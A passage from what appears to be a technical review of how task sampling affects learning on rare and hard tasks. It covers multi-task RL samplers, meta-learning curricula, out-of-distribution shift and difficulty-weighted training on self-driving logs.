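The assumptions limit how widely the theorem applies. Liu and Feng's main example is a model that learns to control surrounding traffic to expose weaknesses in a self-driving car, and uneventful driving provides almost no information for that job. A policy still learning to steer learns a lot from uneventful driving, so the gradients from it don't cancel. They come closer to cancelling once the policy has learned the common cases. Liu and Feng say the other assumption, that gradient size is unrelated to whether an event is critical, holds best at the start of training, when the weights are random. They regard both assumptions as convenient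 for the proof but not strictly required.

Training only on critical events would remove much of the noise, but someone has to identify those events. According to the 2022 version of the paper, the set must include both crashes and near misses that the car handled successfully, because the gradient depends on the difference between penalised and rewarded behaviour. The set should leave out the uneventful part of a drive that ended in a crash.

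### When many parameters must be extreme together

A combination of conditions can be rare even if each condition is common. If the earlier robot arm failed only when all eight randomised parameters were in their worst tenth, uniform sampling would produce that combination with probability 0.1⁸, or once in 100 million episodes on average. A run of a million episodes would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

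Hard regions are often much larger than this. Difficulty may depend on only a few parameters. If only two of the eight matter, a uniform draw puts both in their worst tenth once in 100 episodes. Several different combinations may also cause failure. If having any three of the eight in their worst tenth is enough, about 3.8 per cent of episodes are hard, and if any one is enough, 57 per cent are. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm with 95 randomised parameters. On average, between nine and ten of these were in the worst tenth of their ranges in each draw, so episodes with several adverse settings were common.

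The number of parameters and the rarity of hard tasks are therefore separate problems. The slippery-bridge example had only one parameter, rain intensity, and heavy rain was still rare. A simulator with eight parameters can be hard in half of its range. Liu and Feng make the same distinction in the 2022 version of their paper, and add that a large number of variables makes it harder to use importance sampling, one of the usual remedies for rarity. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often and corrects for this with weights, but these weights introduce variance that can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

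Training near a hard region can also improve performance inside it, so the sampler may not need to sample every difficult combination. A policy trained on low friction and heavy loads separately may cope with both together. How well this works depends on the policy and the physics. For example, a robot that compensates for either problem with more motor power may not have enough power for both.

Even a large hard region usually shrinks as training succeeds. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how random sampling becomes less efficient as this happens. Training on one environment also teaches the policy to handle some of its neighbours, so early random draws bring large gains. Later draws mostly land in areas the policy has already mastered and rarely land repeatedly in the small share it still fails. If the unmastered share falls from 20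 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a batch of 20 that once contained four unmastered tasks on average will contain one only about once in 50 batches.

Liu and Chen's method, PATH, starts with random exploration and later concentrates on environments where the policy seems to have most left to learn. They argue that concentrating from the start would cover less of the range of environments, because the policy has not yet mastered most environments and the sampler would keep choosing a few neighbouring ones.

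### Equal shares and unequal needs

Hard tasks can get too little training even when none of them is rare. Suppose nine out of ten tasks need 100,000 steps of experience each, the tenth needs a million, and learning one does not help with another. Uniform sampling has to run for 10 million steps before the tenth task gets its million. By then, 8.1 million steps have gone to tasks the model had already learned. Sampling each task in proportion to the steps it needs would take 1.9 million steps in total.

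Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, study this imbalance in policies that receive a label identifying the current task. Their sampler, DRATS, favours the tasks that are furthest from a target return. It works as follows:

1. The policy collects a batch of episodes, and DRATS estimates its average return on each task.
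2. For each task i, it calculates the return gap gᵢ, which is the shortfall from the target divided by the difference between the target and the return of a random policy. A gap of 0 means the policy has reached the target, and a gap of 1 means it does no better than random.
3. It calculates a new sampling probability for each task, qᵢ = exp(ηgᵢ) / Σexp(ηgⱼ). This rule is known as a softmax, and a higher η concentrates sampling more strongly on the largest gaps.
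4. It moves the current probabilities part of the way towards the new ones and raises any that fall below a minimum. With k tasks, the minimum in the main experiments was 1/(4k), a quarter of the uniform share.

With ten tasks and η = 8, suppose seven tasks have no gap and three have a gap of 0.5. The softmax gives each hard task 32 per cent of the episodes and each easy one 0.6 per cent. Raising each easy task to the minimum of 2.5 per cent leaves 27.5 per cent for each hard task, compared with 10 per cent under uniform sampling.

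The minimum keeps the policy training on tasks it has already learned and keeps the gap estimates up to date. In small-batch tests, solved tasks sometimes had no episodes in a batch, so their estimated return defaulted to zero. The sampler then treated them as unsolved and moved many episodes back to them if it was changing its probabilities in large steps. Leaving a rare task out of a batch can also slow learning on that task.

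Corrado and colleagues tested DRATS on MT10 and MT50, the 10-task and 50-task versions of MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs manipulation tasks such as opening a window or inserting a peg. They compared it with uniform sampling and three adaptive rules. The first rule sampled tasks more often when their returns were changing fast, the second did so when the model predicted their returns badly, and the third, "hard first", sampled the unsolved tasks with the lowest returns. In their plots, DRATS has the highest average return on both benchmarks, and the improvement comes from the worst tasks.

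On MT10, most of the difference came from three tasks: picking and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. DRATS exceeded uniform sampling's final return on these tasks after 6 million steps. On MT50, DRATS sampled hard tasks such as disassembly with two to three times the probability that other methods used, and reached much higher returns on them. The rules based on changing returns and on prediction errors did no better than uniform sampling on MT50, because they tended to favour easy tasks.

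Hard first had the opposite problem. It abruptly stopped sampling a task once it classed the task as solved. The policy's performance on that task then collapsed, and the policy had to relearn it. The repeated collapses show that forgetting between visits is a practical problem, at least for this kind of training, which discards old data after each update.

A hard task can need much more than an equal share of the data. In a third benchmark, one policy learns to control six simulated robots, so uniform sampling gives each robot about 17 per cent of the episodes. DRATS gave Ant 40 to 70 per cent of the sampling probability for the first 50 million steps and was the only method to learn it. The other methods gave Ant about 30 per cent or less for most of training and made no progress on it. For Humanoid, a two-legged robot with many joints, 25 to 35 per cent was enough, while uniform sampling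 learned more slowly.

### Too little data or conflicting gradients

Researchers usually attribute uneven learning across tasks to *gradient conflict*, in which an update that improves performance on one task reduces it on another. Common remedies change the direction of the combined gradient or give the network more specialised parts. Corrado and colleagues argue that there is a separate cause, which is that some tasks need more data than others. They test this with four navigation tasks on a small grid. The path to the goal gets longer from the first task to the fourth, and the policy gets almost no reward until it reaches the goal.

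In one version of the four-task experiment, each task had its own networks, so an update for one task could not affect another. DRATS still learned all four tasks faster than the alternatives, so gradient conflict cannot explain its advantage there. It was also fastest with shared networks, where learning one task helped with the others. On MT10, it improved average returns even when combined with two network designs meant to reduce gradient conflict.

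Corrado and colleagues also measured how much data each grid task needed for its estimated gradient to reach a given level of agreement with the true one. From easiest to hardest, the amounts were in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. To reach that level on every task, uniform sampling has to give all four as much data as the hardest one needs. That takes 16 units in total, nearly twice the 8.5 units required when sampling in proportion to need.

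Another comparison kept uniform sampling but multiplied each task's return by the probability DRATS would have given it. This gave the hard tasks more weight without collecting more data for them, and the policy learned more slowly than with plain uniform sampling. The easy tasks' lower weights slowed progress on them, so the policy had less early learning to carry over to the hard tasks. DRATS's advantage on the grid must therefore come from the extra data rather than the extra weight.

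The distinction is less clear on the larger benchmarks. Corrado and colleagues write that DRATS leaves the expected gradient unchanged, which is true of each task's own gradient. In a shared network, however, DRATS changes each task's weight in the objective as well as the amount of data it gets.

Running more episodes of a task doesn't always produce more gradient signal. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models, compares several answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their scores. If every answer fails, the scores don't differ, so a very hard task can take up its share of the sampling and contribute nothing. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) corrects for this by building batches in which the usable samples, not just the attempted ones, match the intended proportions.

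### Meta-learners that favour easy tasks

Meta-learning can show the same imbalance. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes poor generalisation across tasks to random task sampling. In *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling* (2022), Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai examined the problem in MAML with a simulated Ant that had to run at a target speed between 0 and 3, where faster targets were harder. Their alternative sampler started with easy and medium speeds, added faster ones in the second half of training, and favoured speeds with low scores. The table shows the results after 1,000 training rounds, averaged over five random seeds.

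| Result on Ant | MAML with random sampling | Matsumoto and colleagues' sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, speeds 0–3 | 44.5 | 44.1 |
| Variance of scores, speeds 0–3 | 1,169 | 354 |
| Highest score at any speed | 87.4 | 71.7 |
| Score at speed 3 | −28.2 | 2.6 |

The two means are almost identical, but random sampling produced a policy that was excellent at slow speeds and poor at fast ones. On a second robot, HalfCheetah, the new sampler again cut the variance, from 748 to 195, but the mean fell from 45.5 to 42.7.

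Longer training raised MAML's scores at fast speeds and tended to lower them at slow ones. Short training was therefore part of the problem, but the tasks also competed with each other. Even after 1,000 rounds, MAML was still behind at the fastest speeds.

Favouring low-scoring tasks was not enough by itself. When Matsumoto and colleagues removed the gradual expansion of the speed range, scores fell at most speeds. The results resembled MAML's when they kept the expansion but sampled at random within it. They think early practice at fast speeds is largely wasted because the Ant has not yet learned to run. DRATS worked well even though it favoured the hardest tasks from the start, perhaps because its policies could make some progress on them straight away.

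Results from image classification are another reason not to concentrate only on the hardest tasks. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) compared samplers for few-shot learning, in which a model learns new categories from a few examples. Sampling every difficulty level equally gave higher accuracy than ordinary random sampling and than favouring easy or hard episodes.

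## Tasks outside the training distribution

A longer training run or a different sampler can reach the rare and hard tasks discussed so far. After deployment, a system can also encounter tasks that its training could never have produced.

### Three gaps between training and use

Suppose a robot learns in simulation to walk to targets at various distances. Deployment can differ from training in three ways. Distant targets may be more common than in training, which is a gap in frequency. Some targets may be farther away than any in the simulator, which is a gap in range. Or there may be wind, which the simulator has no parameter for, so no setting of the simulator matches reality; this is a gap in mechanism. Only the gaps in range and mechanism involve out-of-distribution tasks.

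The same test tasks can be rare in training or absent from it, depending on how the training tasks were drawn. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested robots on targets up to 0.7 units away. In some experiments they drew the training distances uniformly between 0 and 0.5, which excludes the farther targets. In others they used an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, which puts about 5 per cent of training targets between 0.5 and 0.7.

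### A guarantee when only frequencies change

If use raises no task's probability more than k-fold, the mean loss in use is at most the worst-1/k average in training. This applies the earlier result on reweighting and tail averages to a change between training and use, and the proof is short. Let p be the training distribution and q the distribution in use, so that q(τ) ≤ k · p(τ) for every task τ. Then for any number c,

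E_q[ℓ] ≤ c + E_q[ max(ℓ − c, 0) ] ≤ c + k · E_p[ max(ℓ − c, 0) ].

The first step holds because ℓ is never larger than c plus its excess over c. The second step holds because the excess is never negative and q gives no task more than k times its training probability. The right-hand side is the earlier formula for a tail average with x = 1/k, which Lv and colleagues use as a training objective. Choosing the c that minimises the right-hand side gives the guarantee. The argument assumes that the model's loss on each task is the same in use as in training.

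In the earlier ten-task example, one model had a loss of 1 on nine tasks and 21 on the tenth, and another had a loss of 4 on all ten. Each task had a probability of one tenth, so k = 10 allows any mixture of the ten, including the tenth task alone. The guarantee is then 21 for the first model and 4 for the second. For smaller shifts, the first model's guarantee is 1 + 2k, which exceeds 4 when k is above 1.5. The second model is therefore safer if the tenth task could make up more than 15 per cent of use.

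A guarantee for a large shift depends on the average loss over a very narrow tail of training tasks. Ajay and colleagues trained on the exponential distribution and tested on targets between 0.65 and 0.7, which made the farthest targets about 132 times as dense as in training. The guarantee for that shift is the average over the worst 0.75% of training tasks. A random sample of 1,000 training tasks has only seven or eight in that tail, so an estimate of the average would be rough.

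### Why reweighting cannot reach a task with zero probability

The guarantee fails for out-of-distribution tasks because their training probability is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Even a perfect worst-case result for targets up to 0.5 therefore guarantees nothing about a target at 0.7. Lv and colleagues model a shift by selecting some of the training tasks and scaling up their probabilities to sum to 1, so every shifted distribution they consider stays within the training range.

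The guarantee does not cover tasks outside the training range, even if they make up only a small share of use. If one task in a hundred is out of range and has a loss of 1,000, the second model's mean loss rises from 4 to about 14.

In the 2025 paper that introduced Model Predictive Task Sampling, Wang and colleagues give rare traffic accidents and out-of-distribution tasks as examples of the harm done by uniform sampling. A better sampler can add more accidents to training, but it cannot add tasks from outside the distribution it samples from.

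Meta-learning doesn't always solve this problem, even though the model adapts to each new task. Ajay and colleagues analyse a case in which a robot searches for a hidden goal. The robot visits one place per episode, and once it has found the goal, it returns there in every later episode. If it visits the goal's location with probability π in each episode of the search, the search takes 1/π episodes on average. The best search policy for a given training distribution visits each place with a probability proportional to the square root of how often the goal is there.

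Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and half of them get 99 per cent of the training. The best policy takes about 55 episodes to find a goal in the common half and about 547 to find one in the rare half. If the rare half's share falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, finding one of its goals takes about 5,050 episodes. If its share is zero, the best policy for training never searches that half, and the robot never adapts to those goals because it can adapt only after finding the reward.

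In the same analysis, robust training has no advantage if the training distribution is uniform over every possible goal. Uniform sampling is then the best preparation for an unknown shift, as long as no goal is inherently harder to reach than another.

### When practice near the edge helps

A sampler that favours hard tasks may still improve results outside the training range if the hardest training tasks are near the edge, next to the tasks outside it. This requires the loss to change gradually with the task parameters. Wang and colleagues assume that the losses on two tasks differ by at most a constant β times the distance between their parameters, and they use this assumption to rank tasks within the training range. If it also held outside the range, the loss on a task at distance d beyond the edge would be at most the loss at the edge plus βd, so reducing the loss at the edge would reduce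 this upper limit by the same amount.

A simple control system shows how much this can achieve. At each step, the system multiplies its state by a and the controller subtracts g times the old state, so the state changes by a factor of a − g. The system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. In training, a ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Minimising the mean squared factor under uniform sampling gives g = 1, which keeps the system stable for a between 0 and 2. Sampling only the upper half of the range gives g = 1.25, which keeps it stable for a between 0.25 and 2.25.

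| Value of a in use | Factor per step, uniform sampling | Factor per step, upper half only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.90 (stable) | −1.15 (unstable) |
| 2.1 | 1.10 (unstable) | 0.85 (stable) |
| 2.4 | 1.40 (unstable) | 1.15 (unstable) |

Training near the upper edge makes the controller work at a = 2.1 but not at 2.4, and makes it fail at 0.1. The system also shows why the assumption of gradual change may be of little use. The factor varies smoothly with a, but its effects compound. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.99 reduces the state to 37 per cent of its starting value, while 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. A constant β large enough to allow for this would make the bound on the loss almost meaningless.

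Training on tasks at the edge of the training range also helps little if the tasks beyond that edge are physically impossible or need a different strategy, or if the tasks met in deployment lie beyond a different edge. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares uniform sampling with a sampler that spreads training evenly over groups of similar tasks. Performance depended more on how closely the sampled training tasks resembled the test tasks than on the diversity of the training tasks alone. A sampler that favours hard tasks should therefore help outside the training range only if it makes the training tasks more similar to those met in deployment.

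### A lunar lander with weaker and stronger engines

Wang and colleagues trained a policy to control a simulated lunar lander with engine strengths between 4 and 20, then tested it at strengths of 1 to 4 and 20 to 23. They compared uniform sampling with several alternatives, including their own sampler, which predicts which tasks the policy will perform badly on. Their sampler chooses tasks from within the training range, so any advantage outside that range comes from generalisation.

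Every method struggled on the hard settings outside the training range, though the predictive sampler did best there. A method that evaluated twice as many tasks as it needed and trained on the half it performed worse on gave erratic results and generalised poorly even to easier settings outside the range.

The weak-engine test may have been impossible to pass. Wang and colleagues took the lander from Mehta and colleagues. If the minimum engine strength of 7.5 mentioned earlier also applies here, no policy could land at any strength between 1 and 4, so the test would have compared only policies that failed to land. More than a fifth of the training range would be impossible too. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of methods that favour only the worst cases to frequent sampling of unsolvable tasks. Their own sampler also favours tasks whose difficulty is uncertain, which keeps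 it from concentrating on a few impossible settings.

### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested out-of-distribution performance with images. They tuned CLIP, a large model already trained on images and text, on the photographs in ImageNet, treating each labelled image as a task. They then tested it on four other collections: ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-S (sketches) and ImageNet-V (a newer set of photographs). The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

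| Test set | Worst 10%, uniform | Worst 10%, predicted difficulty | Average, uniform | Average, predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.70 | 32.52 | 70.80 | 71.20 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.35 | 18.38 | 49.88 | 51.10 |
| ImageNet-R | 26.20 | 28.21 | 76.91 | 77.60 |
| ImageNet-S | 12.24 | 13.61 | 48.85 | 49.62 |
| ImageNet-V | 24.65 | 25.95 | 64.02 | 64.55 |

The worst 10 per cent must refer to groups of images, because the worst 10 per cent of single images would have an accuracy of zero whenever more than a tenth of all images were misclassified.

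Predicted-difficulty sampling did better than uniform sampling on every measure. Its largest gain was 3.03 points on the worst tenth of ImageNet-A, where accuracy was still very low with both methods. With uniform sampling, accuracy on the worst tenth fell by 16.35 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-A, and predicted-difficulty sampling recovered less than a fifth of that loss. On sketches it recovered about 7 per cent. Training on the actual worst half of each larger batch gave 15.50 per cent on the worst tenth of ImageNet-A, almost the same as uniform sampling, and lowered average accuracy by about 1.5 points.

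These sets are outside the distribution used for tuning, but CLIP's original training data may have included sketches and artwork. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model tuned with either sampler would perform on a kind of image absent from all its training data.

### Policies for different degrees of shift

An engineer who knows which parameter to extend can simply widen the training range. DiAMetR, the method proposed by Ajay and colleagues, instead learns a model of the training tasks and uses it to invent new ones:

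1. It trains an ordinary meta-learning policy on the training tasks and stores the experience.
2. It fits a generative model that compresses each task into a short vector and can turn any such vector back into a reward function or a set of physical dynamics.
3. An adversary shifts the distribution of vectors towards tasks to which the policy adapts badly. A limit on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, restricts how far it can go. A new policy trains on the resulting tasks.
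4. DiAMetR repeats step 3 with larger limits, which produces a set of policies prepared for progressively greater shifts.
5. In use, it tries the policies on real tasks and increasingly favours those with higher returns.

For a gap in frequency, the adversary only has to reweight the existing tasks, so the generative model is unnecessary.

A policy prepared for a large shift searches widely and so adapts more slowly to familiar tasks. In Ajay and colleagues' analysis of the search problem, preparing for too much or too little shift lengthens the search. In their experiments, when the real shift was small, the policy prepared for the largest shift did worse than adaptive selection from the full set of policies. However, when a simulated Ant received a reward at every step, a single intermediate policy did about as well as the full set.

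Ajay and colleagues compared DiAMetR with three other meta-learning methods on tasks such as walking to a target, moving through wind and pushing a block. DiAMetR matched or beat the others on the training distribution and beat them on shifted distributions. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs. The other methods received as much extra experience under the test conditions as DiAMetR did, but this barely changed their results.

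Choosing a policy took 250 trials of one or two episodes each. This is easy to do in a simulator, but some of the trials use unsuitable policies, which could be unacceptable where a single failure does serious harm.

The invented tasks also depend on the designers' assumptions. The generative model for walking tasks has a built-in assumption that the reward is concentrated around a target position, so shifting the vectors produces targets farther away. When Ajay and colleagues used a generic model without this structure, performance on the shifted tasks dropped.

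### An adversary that generates the task distribution

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, also train against an adversary, but theirs generates tasks only within a fixed range. It is a normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns uniform random draws into draws from another distribution with a known density. Training alternates between updating the meta-learner to reduce its mean loss on the generated tasks and updating the flow to raise that loss. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original distribution to the generated one discourages the flow from assigning almost no probability to any part of the original range.

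In the sine-wave problem, the flow concentrated on waves with amplitudes between 3 and 5 and phases between 0 and 1, about 13 per cent of the original box. The table shows the mean squared error over five runs.

| Training method | Original uniform distribution | Adversary's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| MAML trained on the worst tasks in each batch | 0.479 | 0.499 |
| MAML trained against the flow | 0.459 | 0.405 |

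The third method's apparent advantage is mostly on the adversary's distribution, where the comparison favours it because it trained on those tasks. Its improvement on the original distribution is smaller, but it is fairer evidence. Without the KL penalty, the generated distribution collapsed to a diagonal band, and the learner failed badly on the original tasks.

Wang and colleagues state that the method creates no new synthetic tasks, and they recommend starting from a broad base distribution. The method therefore helps with tasks that are in the base distribution but rarely sampled. It can prepare a model for tasks outside that distribution only if someone first widens the distribution to include them.

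### Effects the simulator leaves out

Gaps in mechanism are harder to close because there is no parameter to extend. Varying another parameter sometimes helps by imitating the missing effect. For example, extra friction resembles a headwind when a robot walks into the wind, but not when the robot walks back and the wind pushes it forwards.

Learned task models can have the same limitation. In the wind experiments, DiAMetR's training already included light winds, and its model represented differences between tasks only as a constant added to the robot's next state. The model can therefore generate stronger winds, but not a drag force that grows with the robot's speed.

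One test for such gaps is to change something the training tasks never varied. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) trains models of dynamical systems to minimise the average loss on the worst tasks. It evaluates them on white-noise inputs like those in training, and separately on two other kinds of input signal. A model could handle unusual systems well and still fail on an unfamiliar signal, and a single combined score might hide that failure.

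Human knowledge can partly replace missing data. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) considers target tasks produced by a different mechanism from the training tasks. Experts answer questions about which tasks are similar, and the method uses their answers to favour training tasks with a related causal structure, without any data from the target task. On large medical data sets, the method adapted better than the alternatives and reduced the harm from misleading training tasks. It still needs some training tasks that share relevant causes with the target task.

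A method that doesn't rely on learned experience can be safer when the problem changes. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes an evaluation by Ma and colleagues in which learned optimisation methods failed on problems from a new distribution, while classical algorithms remained robust. The same paper says that broader training improves generalisation. Another option is to adapt directly to the target problem without a fixed training distribution, but the system then makes its early mistakes on the real task.

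## Autonomous driving: rare dangerous events in mostly ordinary data

Developers of self-driving cars often train on logs, the recordings that a fleet makes on public roads. Each task is a short stretch of recorded driving, and uniform sampling draws every stretch with equal probability. As with the replayed transitions described earlier, each kind of event therefore gets the same share of training as it has in the log. A large log contains many dangerous events, but they make up a tiny share of it.

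### How often dangerous events occur

In the 2022 version of their paper on the "curse of rarity", Liu and Feng put the fatality rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. They also cite California's figures for 2021, when automated test cars disengaged, meaning control passed to the human driver, about once every 50,000 miles. Many disengagements involve no near miss, so this rate only roughly indicates how often those cars met something they couldn't handle, and it doesn't describe the driverless services of 2026. Near misses are harder to count because the total depends on how close a miss has to be to qualify.

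At these rates, a log of 100,000 miles would contain about two disengagements and have a roughly one-in-a-thousand chance of including a fatality. Most of the rest is uneventful. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of the log from Waymo, the robotaxi company where they worked, in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. In about half of the sample, the car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

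### Rarity in each part of the software

Liu and Feng use "curse of rarity" to mean the combination of rare safety-critical events and the huge number of variables in a driving environment. They argue that it doesn't matter whether these events have a long-tailed distribution in the statistical sense. Besides the noisy gradients discussed earlier, the 2024 version of the paper describes how the curse affects each part of a self-driving system.

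In perception data, common objects can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods handle ratios below about a thousand to one. A crash may also require a run of errors, which is much rarer than a single error. Misclassifying an object in one video frame is often harmless, but misclassifying it in many consecutive frames can cause a crash.

A small error in predicting a jaywalker's path can make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. A decision-making system that imitates recorded drivers has few examples of them handling emergencies.

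Failure data becomes even scarcer as a car's driving improves. A car that fails half as often has to drive twice as far, on average, before its next failure.

More data on rare events may not be the only solution. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, so a system that generalised as well as they do might not need many examples of each emergency. They also suggest preventing dangerous situations, for instance with formal safety rules or roadside sensors. Changing the sampler only makes better use of the rare events that developers have already recorded or generated, and does not directly improve generalisation or prevent dangerous situations.

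### A difficulty score for recorded driving

Bronstein and colleagues tested in 2022 whether a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, learns better from harder recordings. Their log held more than 14,000 hours of driving, which they cut into over five million ten-second segments. Nothing in the log marked a segment as difficult, and repeatedly running the new planner on every segment to find out would have cost too much. They used results that Waymo's engineers already had from testing other planners:

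1. The engineers regularly let planners under development re-drive recorded segments in simulation. Bronstein and colleagues collected 5,600 examples in which the planner was responsible for a collision or near miss, and 80,000 in which it was not.
2. They turned each segment into two overhead images, one of the car's own path and one of the road and the other road users' paths. A network compressed each image into a list of numbers, after learning to recognise whether two images came from the same segment.
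3. A small second network learned to predict the simulated outcome from those numbers. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the difficulty score.
4. They scored a separate log, recorded at least six months later, and divided it into ten equal buckets from easiest to hardest.

The score ranks segments but is not a probability of collision, because the training examples contained far more failures than the simulations did. It averaged 0.013 in the easiest bucket and 0.573 in the hardest, and only about 0.5 per cent of segments scored above 0.85.

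The new planner learned by imitating recorded driving. A second network was trained to distinguish the planner's driving from the recordings, while the planner was trained to make them indistinguishable. Although the new planner differed substantially from those used to build the score, its collision rate rose with the score. Segments that were hard for the earlier planners were therefore mostly hard for the new one too.

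### Training on harder segments

Bronstein and colleagues trained planners on different selections of the log, with ten random seeds for each. One sampler, confusingly named "Uniform-10%", spreads training roughly evenly over difficulty scores, not segments. Since few segments have high scores, this gives the hardest bucket about 57 per cent of the training and the easiest about 2 per cent. Another sampler starts with equal shares and gradually shifts until the hardest bucket gets about 35 per cent and the easiest about 1 per cent.

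The table gives results on 20,000 test segments drawn uniformly from the log. The first four columns show the percentage of segments with each kind of failure. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the distance the recorded driver covered.

| Training data | Collision | Off road | Wrong route | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, uniform | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 3.33 | 81.21 |
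| Random tenth, uniform | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 3.28 | 81.12 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 5.91 | 81.88 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 3.10 | 77.95 |
| Even over scores | 1.17 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 80.67 |
| Gradual shift | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.19 | 2.92 | 80.48 |

Ten times as much uniformly sampled data made no significant difference. Choosing harder segments reduced collisions. Compared with training on the whole log, shifting gradually towards harder segments cut them by about 14 per cent, and sampling evenly across scores cut them by about 20 per cent. These differences are a little over twice their standard errors, so they are probably real but not precisely measured. The planner trained on the easiest tenth collided nearly three times as often as the one trained on the whole log, but followed the route best.

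The results by difficulty explain why the gradual shift did best overall. On the hardest 10% and the hardest 1% of test segments, the two samplers that concentrated most on difficult driving had much lower collision rates than uniform sampling. On easy segments they did no better, and sometimes worse, particularly at staying on the road and on the route. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that easy segments had become too rare in training. Uniform sampling had weakened the planner on dangerous driving for the same reason.

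The gradual shift gained less on the hardest segments but kept performance on the easy ones. Training on only the hardest 1 per cent of the log was too selective and gave an overall failure rate of 3.66 per cent. Combining the hardest 10 per cent with the easiest 10 per cent lowered the rate to 2.94 per cent but used twice as much data as the other selections.

These collision rates come from a research planner that isn't fit for the road. It collided in 1.46 per cent of ten-second segments, or about once every 11 minutes. The experiment therefore can't show how much resampling helps a system that already goes many thousands of miles between failures.

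The other road users in these tests also followed their recorded paths, whatever the planner did. A further test used busier segments, and the other vehicles could react. The sampler that drew evenly across scores again had a lower collision rate, at 1.16 per cent against 1.47 for uniform sampling. But it also made less progress, at 75.5 per cent against 84.6, so some of the extra safety may have come from slower driving.

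### More practice or more weight

Bronstein and colleagues used a sampler that drew more often from the buckets on which the planner currently had the highest loss, with the loss weights described earlier to keep the original objective. In its stronger setting, the sampler soon drew from the hardest bucket at least 75 per cent of the time.

Without corrective weights, this sampler had the lowest collision rate in the study, 1.06 per cent. With half-strength correction, the rate was 1.47 per cent, about the same as with uniform sampling. With full correction, it was 1.99 per cent, and the overall failure rate rose to 3.93 per cent. A milder version of the sampler also did worse with full correction (1.63 per cent) than without it (1.32 per cent).

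So in driving, the benefit seems to have come from giving hard segments more weight in the objective, not just from training on them more often. Corrado and colleagues found the reverse on their four-task grid, where extra data helped and extra weight alone slowed learning. Noise may explain part of the difference. If the hardest bucket gets 75 per cent of the draws, fully correcting for this oversampling multiplies its loss by about 0.13 and the losses of the other nine buckets by an average of at least 3.6. Training then depends on occasional, heavily weighted easy segments.

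One setting complicates this account. With the milder sampler and a rule that let the weights depart slightly from full correction, collisions fell to 1.16 per cent and overall failures to 2.83 per cent, the lowest in the study. Larger departures removed the benefit. Bronstein and colleagues tried 15 adaptive settings, some with as few as four seeds, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

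### Adding a penalty for collisions

Imitation learning rewards resemblance to recorded driving, so a planner that drives realistically but scrapes a parked car can still score well, however the training data are sampled. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) therefore combines imitation with reinforcement learning, using a reward that penalises the planner for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge.

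They trained on 6.4 million ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They also trained on the hardest 10 per cent (400,000 segments) and the hardest 1 per cent (40,000), as ranked by Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty model. The table shows the percentage of test segments with a collision or an off-road event, averaged over three seeds. "Imitation" is the same kind of method Bronstein and colleagues used.

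| Method | Training data | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.79 |
| Imitation and reward | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 |
| Imitation and reward | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 |
| Imitation and reward | Hardest 1% | 3.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.38 |

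Training by imitation alone on the hardest tenth of the log, instead of the full log, cut failures on the hardest 1 per cent of tests by 42 per cent. The average failure rate over all tests barely changed, from 2.48 to 2.45 per cent. If the "hardest 50%" tests represent half of the full test set, the failure rate on the easier half must have risen from about 1.6 to 2.7 per cent. This is a rough inference, because the test sets were sampled separately and the results varied between seeds, but it agrees with Bronstein and colleagues' finding about simple driving.

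Adding the reward while keeping uniform sampling reduced the failure rate on the hardest 1 per cent to 3.72 per cent, a larger reduction than resampling achieved without the reward. Combining the reward with resampling reduced it to 2.59 per cent. Part of the apparent sampling problem was therefore a problem with the loss. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of each method trained on hard segments and found 16 side-on scrapes under imitation and eight with the reward.

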